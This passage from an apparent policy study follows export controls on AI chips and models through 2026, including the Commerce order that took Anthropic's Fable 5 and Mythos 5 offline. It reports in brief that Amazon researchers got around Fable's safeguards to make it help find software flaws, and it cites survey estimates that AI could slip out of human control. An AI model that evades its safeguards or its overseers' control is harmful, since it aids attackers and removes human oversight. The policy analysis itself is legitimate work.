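#### Renting chips abroad

These rules governed who could receive a chip, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips in another country. BIS had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, had sold this kind of access.

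BIS restricted the practice in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter files reports.

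Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it is working with. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so:

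12,000,000 ÷ (1,980 × 8) ≈ 760 chips

A thousand H100s would need about eighteen months to repeat the training of GPT-4, by the estimate used earlier for Gladstone's plan, so 760 would need about two years. That is a fairly strict limit for a company trying to match the leading models of 2026, though better algorithms will loosen it over time. When data centres share work, BIS counts them as a single system and adds up their computing power. A customer might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected centres, but training one large model that way would be hard.

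BIS justified the controls on nonproliferation grounds. It wrote that access to this much computing power could help an adversary develop "more effective weapons of mass destruction", carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. It exempted the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts because it did not consider them a comparable threat.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. In seven months, the Treasury had gone from warning banks about Mythos to writing another department's chip rules.

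The November rule also formally deleted the diffusion rule, including the control-list entry for model weights. That entry was the only published control on AI models, and BIS removed it five months after the Commerce secretary had restricted two models by letter.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June 2026. They had the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 was for general use and had more safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 was for selected users. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, the British AI Security Institute and private testers. The day after the release, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of advanced models. The tests would cover cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, as well as AI research that could accelerate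 those risks. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that the government's letter arrived two days after the essay.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to help find software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two sharply different accounts of how serious this was. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without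 any bypass.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg, which saw a copy, reports in News Times (2026) that Anthropic had to apply for a licence before any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country), including deemed export" of either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's employees in the United States. Reuters, in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, reports that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. He did not explain what had raised that risk in the three days since the models' release.

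Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not check users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people were using the recalled model.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this was the aim. Officials had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and one told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. If so, foreigners' access would not have been the main concern. But the letter cut off American users only because Anthropic could not quickly tell them apart from foreigners. A company that checked nationality at sign-up could obey the same letter and keep serving Americans.

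Commerce relaxed the restriction in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew both controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

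By then Anthropic had trained new classifiers to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. CyberScoop reports that the classifiers stopped the techniques 99.9 per cent of the time, and that CAISI had tested them. Anthropic expected them to block harmless programming requests more often too, which would hinder people who use the model to repair software.

The company also gave undertakings. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three:

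- Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them before others found them.
- It would work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models.
- It would report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The company announced further steps, including early access to its frontier models for government testers and a common scale for rating how serious a bypass is, developed with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that the controls on both models had ended. The second undertaking probably matters most, since it covers models that did not yet exist and so outlasts the dispute over these two.

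### Whether using a model is an export

Early legal commentators had to guess at the letter's basis because neither side had released the text. Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* both identify two legal grounds.

The first ground, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An AI model that is exceptionally good at hacking fits that description well enough, but members of the House questioned the procedure in a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they believed the statute required before it could identify a technology as emerging.

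The following month, Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from State, Defense and Energy. His testimony concerns how BIS notifies a company of a licence requirement. It does not obviously settle how Commerce must decide that a technology counts as "emerging", so it supports the second ground better than the first.

The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for that concern. But the provision names particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, and Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Britons too. Commerce could fairly reply that a Chinese intelligence officer would probably hide their name and location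 when opening an account. But if that risk of diversion justified controls on every foreigner, the list of countries would have almost no effect.

#### The earlier opinions on remote access

Both grounds also require an export of something the regulations cover. Anthropic's customers send text to the company's computers and get text back, without receiving a copy of Fable. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Mayer Brown found those opinions still posted on the BIS website. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS's position applies only if foreign users cannot download the software or receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. Ordinary use of Fable appears to meet all of these conditions.

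Deemed exports raise a similar problem because they require a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, since nothing has been revealed. A user who asks Fable a question never sees its weights or design.

Commerce could answer by pointing to distillation. If a rival can reproduce much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers, then selling access may amount to transferring the technology gradually. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the regulations expressly exclude the finished program from deemed exports. The analogy is good but not conclusive, because distillation may be much easier than reverse engineering,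 and BIS was not considering distillation when it wrote the exclusion.

Rozenshtein suggested another argument before the letter was public. If Fable wrote instructions needed to build or use a controlled cyber tool, those instructions might themselves be "technology", and the user would certainly have received them. This would be a stronger case for blocking particular answers. But Lutnick's letter imposed the requirement on the two models by name, and Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any controlled item whose development, production or use required them.

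Commerce's legal case was strongest for restricting Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the weights. Weights are the technology itself, and giving them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco looks much like a standard deemed export. Yet on 26 June Lutnick exempted those employees for Mythos 5 while keeping the restriction on Fable's ordinary users, for which his legal argument was weakest. Rozenshtein had pointed out a practical reason to let the employees back in, which was that some of them might be needed to repair the safeguards.

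Anthropic could also have argued that the regulations exempt widely published software. Harvard Law Review considers this plausible, but the company's better argument is that users never receive the software, which makes it hard to say that Anthropic has published it to them.

The House seems to have shared the doubts about whether BIS has power over remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power. This is only modest evidence, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove uncertainty about a power an agency may already have. BIS's own action against rented chips in November is perhaps stronger evidence. It put the licence requirement on the physical chips going into the data centre rather than declaring renting to be an export, which left most of its old position unchanged.

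#### The customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that builds software for lawyers, sued on 23 June in federal court in Washington. Its platform was built on Fable 5, and it had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction to block its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed that it had a contractual right to use the model and that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

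Others could sue, and Anthropic had reasons not to. It was negotiating with Commerce, preparing to sell shares to the public, and already in court against another department. Legion's case directly raised the question of remote access, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which presumably left the court with much less to decide. Any short-lived letter creates this problem, because the harm to a business can end before a judge has time to rule on whether the letter was lawful.

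### Security or retaliation

The other case arose from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record of its reasons as "slim". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her view that an "empty invocation of national security" does not entitle officials to retaliate. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reports that she found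 the Pentagon had punished the company for its criticism, and that the government was expected to contest the ruling.

A court found that part of the same administration had retaliated a few months earlier, which makes retaliation in June easier to believe. Hegseth also publicly celebrated the export letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability, and if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the ability that worried officials was already on sale elsewhere. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, quotes a security researcher who had read the findings and thought Amazon's testers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

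There is also reasonable evidence that the security concern was real. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic's products went offline. By several accounts, the government first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. It lifted the controls once the company had fixed the problem and CAISI had tested the fix. Officials who mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic could have kept the controls in place longer. Two weeks after the letter, the government also asked OpenAI, which had much better relations with the administration, to hold back a model. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) allows that the order may have answered a legitimate concern or may have been disproportionate, but rejects the idea that it was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

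Asked about reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had contacted the White House, Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the part of Commerce that does such work. A CAISI assessment from before the evening of 12 June would be the best evidence for his account. CEPA, a think tank, says the shutdown came within 24 hours of Amazon's complaint, which would have left time for only a brief check. But testers had examined the model before its release, so they had earlier work to build on.

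Fear of hacking probably explains why officials wanted Fable restricted. The bad relationship may better explain why they set a deadline of an hour and a half on a Friday evening and sent the company a letter without the technical evidence. Both motives could easily have coexisted in an administration whose departments disagreed about many other issues. They are hard to separate because Commerce used a private letter, so it did not have to publish findings that outsiders could compare with its treatment of other companies.

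### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos, but the government asked it to begin with vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company did not consider the process quite optimal. On 8 July, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

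The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the Anthropic letter, the GPT-5.6 preview and the unpublished voluntary framework together work as a licensing system, though none would be enough alone. Companies have seen what happened to Anthropic, so one that receives a "request" has to consider the consequences of refusing. The government in effect decides who gets a model early and when the public may have it.

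People with quite different politics reached the same conclusion. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, argued that the executive order had created an involuntary approval system. Its chief complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements. Transformer noted that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, but thought this was the worst version of the idea because it was arbitrary and came after release.

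Kessler came close to confirming this to the committee. When Representative Ami Bera asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

The order has a clause against mandatory licences, so no official has to approve a release before it is legal. Anthropic put Fable on sale on 9 June without breaking any rule. OpenAI agreed to a twelve-day delay, and Commerce used a separate legal power against one company over a specific weakness that it later accepted had been repaired. Governments often ask for voluntary cooperation while keeping a compulsory power in reserve. CEPA is critical of the shutdown but accepts that voluntary frameworks may in practice need "tools with real coercive weight".

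This is right about the law but less convincing about what a company can do in practice. Anthropic declined a request to withdraw a model and lost it three days after launch. OpenAI accepted a request and waited for permission it did not formally need. Officials were still clearing companies' trusted partners in mid-September. By then, a prudent company would get official approval before fully releasing a model with strong hacking skills and customers around the world.

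Still, this falls short of the licensing that Gladstone proposed in 2024, which would have applied before a developer trained a powerful model. Export control applies only when a foreign person might obtain something. It would not stop a company from training a dangerous system or using it internally with American staff. Lutnick's letter concerned foreign spies, so it did not address a model that acted against its own operators. An ordinary licence applicant can also read the criteria, get a decision with reasons, and appeal. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, objected to the absence of such rules, saying that major policy was increasingly being made through private letters to individual companies.

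BIS was also poorly prepared to run a permanent approval system for models. It relies on CAISI for technical judgments, and in July it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million. It had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Representative Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler told him that more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security, though he expected the government to write more rules on releasing frontier models.

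## Which mandates made uptake possible, and what the two theories explain

Commerce's export office had the strongest powers of any office that took up catastrophic AI risk, but it relied on CAISI to judge whether a model was dangerous. The table compares it with the other nine offices in the six cases. The last column lists which of the five conditions for a bureaucratic home each office met in full: a duty, staff, money, authority over others, and survival through a change of government.

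| Office | Threat it already handled | Legal power over others | Can it act without a new rule? | Classified staff and facilities | Footing of its AI work | Conditions met in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House science office | None | Advice | No | None for this work | Subcommittee charter | None |
| Defence commission on AI | None, as a new body | Advice | No | Borrowed staff | Temporary statute | None |
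| State's nonproliferation bureau | Spread of weapons | Conditions on grants | Yes, for grants | Staff, no laboratories | Contract and grants | Survival, for chemical and biological models |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear weapons and secrets | Control of nuclear secrets | Yes | Both | Presidential memorandum | Duty until June 2026, survival |
| Homeland Security's weapons office | Chemical, biological and nuclear attacks | Advice | No | Some staff | Executive order | None |
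| American institute (CAISI) | None, as a new body | None | No | Few | Commerce's decision, agreements with companies | Duty, staff, money, survival |
| British institute | None, as a new body | None | No | Through partner agencies | Government decision | Duty, staff, money, survival |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Hacking and espionage | Sets the threshold, but companies volunteer | Yes, for the threshold | Both | Executive order and memorandum | Duty, staff |
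| Treasury | Attacks on banks | None over developers | Yes, to convene banks | Relies on the NSA | Executive order | Duty |
| Commerce's export office | Spread of military technology | Licences, backed by penalties | Yes, by private letter | Relies on other agencies | 2018 statute | Authority, and survival for chips |

No office met all five. The two institutes came closest, but neither can make a company do anything. The NSA and the Treasury gained new powers in 2026 and have not been through a change of government since then.

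### What went with uptake and with survival

Six of the ten offices already guarded against a related threat, and they mostly took up the part of AI risk that resembled it. The nuclear agency tested for nuclear secrets, the NSA tested for hacking, and the Treasury worried about the software that banks use. State's bureau went further in 2022, when it asked about misalignment, but its later calls for proposals returned to theft and chemical and biological weapons. The British institute, which had no earlier threat to guard against, took on the widest range of dangers, including loss of control.

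An office could take up the issue more easily if its mandate already covered a relevant threat, but that does not explain when it did so. Several of these agencies sat on the White House's AI subcommittee in 2016, and their basic mandates barely changed between then and when they acted on advanced models. State took six years to act, and the Treasury took ten.

Classified staff and laboratories mattered less than one might expect. Testers could hardly have examined nuclear questions without them, and they helped with hacking, but the Treasury and both institutes began work with little of either. The power to act without writing a rule seems to have affected speed more than uptake. Commerce got two models taken offline in an evening by sending Anthropic a private letter, whereas it spent months on a published rule for model weights that it never enforced.

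An office's legal basis did not reliably predict whether it survived. Homeland Security's weapons office had a basis in statute but closed in 2026. The American institute had no statutory basis and lost the executive order behind it, but continued under a new name. Both had defenders in Congress, but the institute was also useful to AI companies and to an administration that wanted reports on Chinese models.

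The 2018 export control law did more to preserve the Commerce Department's power over AI models than the department's own rule did. Commerce could still restrict models under the law after it dropped the rule.

Most American work on AI has a weaker legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that, as of June 2025, Congress had passed no law creating broad regulatory powers over AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President. Many of these were executive orders, which a later president can revoke as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's.

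### Whether officials lacked belief or authority

Offices with suitable mandates may have waited because their staff either doubted the danger or believed in it but could do nothing. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, provides the most detailed evidence on what security professionals think.

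Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and respondents' suggestions. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 of them completed a questionnaire of more than 70 questions for $150. About 87 per cent had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The Future of Life Institute supported the project. The researchers warn that their sample probably contains too many people who already consider AI important.

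| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Which AI threats to US security rank in your top three? | Misuse by adversaries 72%, automated disinformation 51%, security flaws in AI systems 39%, people gradually ceding agency to AI 39% |
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%, with the middle half of answers between 15% and 75% |
| How likely is an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents put it at 10% or higher |
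| What are the most significant gaps in defences against AI threats? | Speed of response 59%, legal and regulatory frameworks 48%, coordination between government and companies 38% |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a web summary of the survey, gives the median for loss of control, 33 per cent, as the share of respondents who expected it to happen, apparently in error. The page describes the scenario as one in which nobody could regain control, yet most respondents thought a catastrophe on the scale of 10 million deaths unlikely. Many must have imagined an uncontrolled system that does limited damage, or read the question loosely.

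The report's most quoted finding is that 61 per cent of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they thought society should accept. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61 per cent is about 34 people. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, which may mean they found the risk just tolerable.

Even with these discounts, belief in the risk was clearly common among the people who answered. The evidence on authority is less direct, because no published finding covers whether respondents' own offices had the power to act. Two results suggest that authority was scarce. In open comments, respondents said there was no process for turning a warning sign of lost control into a decision, and nearly half chose law and regulation as one of the main gaps.

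Other comments suggest that belief was also scarce, at least among respondents' colleagues. Many respondents thought the national security community underestimated how fast AI was improving, and one complained that it was still "fighting the war of 2023". The team began collecting answers only 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the survey cannot show what officials believed in 2016 or 2021.

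The cases help to separate the two explanations. For misuse, some authority existed long before anyone used it. Commerce had been sending private export letters for years when Amazon's researchers gave it evidence about a particular model. Until then, officials had lacked a danger they could point to. For loss of control, both institutes have employed people who already take the risk seriously, but neither institute can order a company to stop training a model or using it internally. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked 42 respondents a set of cyber-security questions, and none was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits. Persuading such people further would probably achieve little unless their offices also gained new powers.

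### How well multiple streams fits

Kingdon's framework explains the large steps best. Britain's taskforce came five months after ChatGPT's release, and Biden's executive order came eleven months after it. In 2026 the Treasury summoned the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and Trump signed an order eight weeks later. In each episode officials relied on methods they already had.

The signing of Trump's order also fits later work on the framework. Herweg and colleagues describe a second stage, after an issue has reached the agenda, in which a leader tries to win enough support for a decision and may offer concessions to get it. Bessent, Wiles and Cairncross did much the same when they revived the draft with a review period of 30 days instead of 90.

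The earlier steps fit Kingdon's framework badly. Congress created its defence commission in 2018, and Commerce announced its chip controls in October 2022, without a disaster or a new president to prompt them. State's call for proposals, which closed just before the release of ChatGPT, is the hardest step to explain. China was making progress in AI throughout the period, so treating that progress as the open window would explain uptake in any year. A better defence of the framework is that commissioning a study does not yet put an issue on the government's agenda. The framework would then explain when an issue becomes large, but not how an office first becomes interested in it.

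#### Who chose whom

Policy entrepreneurs did look for venues in the early years. The Harris brothers searched for a responsible office, and their co-founder Mark Beall kept looking after he left Gladstone. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes a later House hearing on China at which Beall testified about superintelligence. Representative Jill Tokuda asked whether loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own" could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Beall's efforts look much like venue shopping, since he had by then taken the issue to a nonproliferation bureau, to voters through a super PAC, and to a committee concerned with China.

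After 2022, officials more often took the initiative. Sunak's government recruited Hogarth, Bessent summoned the banks, and Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Policy entrepreneurs seem to have mattered most while few senior people were interested. After that, they seem to have mattered because they supplied staff and draft proposals.

#### Whether the streams were separate

Kingdon assumed that problems and proposals develop independently, but in April 2026 Anthropic supplied both the problem that alarmed officials and much of the first response to it. Herweg and colleagues acknowledge that scholars dispute this assumption, but answer that the streams need only flow "as if they are independent". This keeps the framework usable for Mythos but makes it harder to prove wrong.

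Public opinion, which belongs to Kingdon's political stream, seems to have had little influence on the security side of the issue. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared some 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 from members of Congress. In weeks when the public tweeted unusually often about AI (one standard deviation more), members posted about 22 per cent more tweets about it than their average. Schiff found no such link for tweets about international competition and suggests that members may rely on military and geopolitical experts on that subject. This is plausible, but members posted only 187 tweets about competition in the three years, so a modest public influence would have been very hard to detect.

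Multiple streams theory therefore explains the timing of the major steps in 2023 and 2026 and why officials preferred tools they knew, but it poorly explains how the work quietly began.

### How well punctuated equilibrium fits

In several of these cases the issue reached a new venue before people began describing it differently, the reverse of the sequence that Baumgartner and Jones emphasise. When Congress set up the defence commission, legislators still tweeted more than twice as often about innovation or ethics as about competition with China, according to Schiff's data. By 2025, the race with China had become the dominant concern about AI in Congress, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025).

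The other dates follow the same order. The State Department's bureau asked about "proliferation" sixteen months before Gladstone delivered a report that called the risks "WMD-like". The American institute chaired a taskforce of security agencies about seven months before Commerce removed "safety" from the institute's name. In Britain, security officials joined the advisory board in 2023, well over a year before the British institute's name changed in the same way.

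This is consistent with the theory, because image and venue can each influence the other, but it counts against a simpler account in which advocates won over the security agencies by redescribing AI as a weapon. The agencies already had terms for dangerous technology and applied them to AI once they took up the issue. This then made AI look more like a security matter to everyone else.

The description may now be changing again. *What Washington says about AGI*, an online analysis from January 2026, used one language model to research every member of Congress's public statements on AI and another to score them. It found about 20 members who took human-level AI seriously, and roughly a third of those it lists were mainly worried about losing a race with China. The author calls the scores noisy, but the list includes all four sponsors of the Hawley-Blumenthal and Lieu-Moran bills, which deal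 with loss of control and emergency shutdown.

By September the concern had spread, and lawmakers from both parties were floating proposals amid fears that developers were losing control of their models, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. By early December, this new description of the issue had not yet moved it to a new venue. If that is still true after a year or two of the new Congress, it would be real evidence against Baumgartner and Jones.

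#### One burst of attention or two

The best available count is Stanford HAI's tally of witnesses at congressional hearings on AI, which found 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts jumps like the sevenfold rise from 2022 to 2023. The number stayed high, which suggests that the alarm of 2026 added to an existing burst of attention.

The history of the offices looks more like two bursts, because the venues changed as well as the amount of attention. In the first, Biden gave tasks to many agencies and both countries founded institutes. A partial retreat followed when Trump revoked Biden's order and Commerce abandoned its rule on models. In the second burst, different offices took the lead on a single danger, hacking.

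No available count settles this. Stanford HAI's figures cover AI of every kind and stop in 2025. It counted 113 witnesses under general AI governance and 74 under national security and defence, but had no category for catastrophic risk. Researchers could search for testimony on catastrophic risk in *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of congressional hearings from 1997 to 2024, but it also ends before Mythos.

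Budgets are a harder test of the theory, since its main statistical evidence comes from them. Britain's taskforce did bring a jump in spending, but American sums were small by comparison, and Trump's order on covered models came with no new funds. Measured by spending, the American government's burst of attention has come with hardly any burst of policy.

The theory was also first developed to explain how policy monopolies collapse, and no such monopoly existed in 2016. One may be forming now around the NSA's secret threshold, since few outsiders have the knowledge or the clearance to object to it. But Commerce, Congress and the companies still have strong interests in how the government tests models.

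### Other explanations

#### Securitisation

In securitisation theory, an issue becomes a security matter when someone with standing presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued and an audience accepts this, whether or not the threat is real. Officials can then justify secrecy, haste and other exceptional measures.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. They separated language about threats, which names an enemy and demands urgent action, from language about risks, which describes diffuse future harms and calls for precaution. They then labelled passages by topic. The defence commission's text mentioned China 696 times. It also differed sharply from Biden's 2023 order in what it discussed:

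| Share of labelled passages | Defence commission | Biden's order |
|---|---|---|
| Militarisation | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| Regulation | 3.34% | 20.32% |

The pattern suggests that institutions describe AI in terms of their own mandates. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also consider whether the president explains the pattern, since most of the threat-based texts came from Trump's first term and most of the risk-based ones from Biden's. They leave the question open, partly because an order Trump signed in 2020 reads more like Biden's. Biden's chip controls, aimed largely at China, are another reason to doubt that the president alone explains the pattern.

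The theory explains well how some decisions were made in 2026, such as the Friday-evening letter to Anthropic and the secret framework for covered models. It explains the routine work less well. As Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out, Biden's reporting requirement resembles ordinary rules for medicines and aircraft. The strongest language did not determine the response either. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and named humanity as the thing to protect. But most American offices responded by testing for the particular weapons they already knew.

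#### Competition between agencies

Agencies may also take up an issue to gain influence or to keep a rival from getting it. This fits May 2026 fairly well, when Commerce and the intelligence agencies both wanted to test models. It doesn't fit the earlier period, when officials apparently sent Gladstone's founders elsewhere. Agencies started competing once the president and the cabinet were paying attention. They were probably not competing for larger budgets, because the order did not increase them.

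#### Company preferences

AI companies gained more access to the discussion. According to Stanford HAI, industry supplied 13 per cent of witnesses at AI hearings in the 2017–2018 Congress and 37 per cent in the Congress that began in 2025. The share of government witnesses fell from 35 to 10 per cent.

Companies' preferences may explain why hardly any of the offices compared has power over developers, which is the offices' most common weakness. Voluntary testing suited the companies, and both countries adopted it. Neither multiple streams nor punctuated equilibrium explains this nearly as well. But companies were apparently divided over the May draft of Trump's order, and no developer wanted a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

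#### Changes of president

The change of president in 2025 explains many of the changes to names and documents, such as the US institute's new title and the withdrawal of the rule on model weights. The preference for security offices predates it, since Biden had already given classified testing to the NSA and the nuclear agency. The change also cannot explain why Trump's administration turned back towards testing in 2026, well into the same presidency. In Britain, a Labour government replaced a Conservative one and kept its own institute.

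### The limits of ten offices

With seven columns and only ten rows, someone could find a feature that fits almost any theory. The rows are also not independent. Biden's memorandum gave tasks to the nuclear agency and the American institute on the same day, and Anthropic's Mythos models led the NSA, the Treasury and Commerce to act. A few people, such as Matheny and Beall, appear in more than one case.

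Much of the story also comes from people with a stake in it. Gladstone's founders are the main source for their search through Washington, Anthropic for the nuclear classifier's results, and unnamed officials for the arguments over Trump's order. Each had reasons to exaggerate their own foresight or someone else's obstruction. These biases affect accounts of motives much more than dates, so the order of events is more reliable than any explanation of why an official acted.

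The comparison is weakest on offices that never took up the issue. Most members of the White House's 2016 subcommittee do not appear in these cases. If several of them also handled a related threat and had suitable tools, those features would explain much less than they seem to. Studying those agencies would test both theories better than another account of an office that did act.

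## What treating AI risk as nonproliferation gained and lost

Most of the offices that took up catastrophic AI risk ended up with the same part of it, which was keeping dangerous capability out of hostile hands. Their powers suited that work. Whether AI suits it is a separate matter, and it depends on four premises that nonproliferation officials seldom have to spell out, because nuclear material meets them so well:

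1. The danger lies in particular capabilities that somebody can identify.
2. Few actors have those capabilities.
3. Governments can deny them to everyone else.
4. Denial does more good than harm.

### Nuclear material and AI compared

An inspector can weigh uranium and measure how enriched it is, so people rarely disagree about where the danger lies. Testers can similarly check whether a model turns a known software flaw into a working attack. Biological risk is harder to measure, because a model's advice matters only if the user can also get materials and do the laboratory work. Unlike stored uranium, a model may also become more dangerous after its release. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, warns that someone may find techniques that suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

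Khlaaf and West (2025), of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to comparing AI to weapons. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that AI is instead a tool for automation or for supporting decisions. If so, the danger depends on what people connect a model to, which a test of the model alone cannot show. This argument is convincing for software that suggests targets to a commander, but less so for a model that can break into a network with little help.

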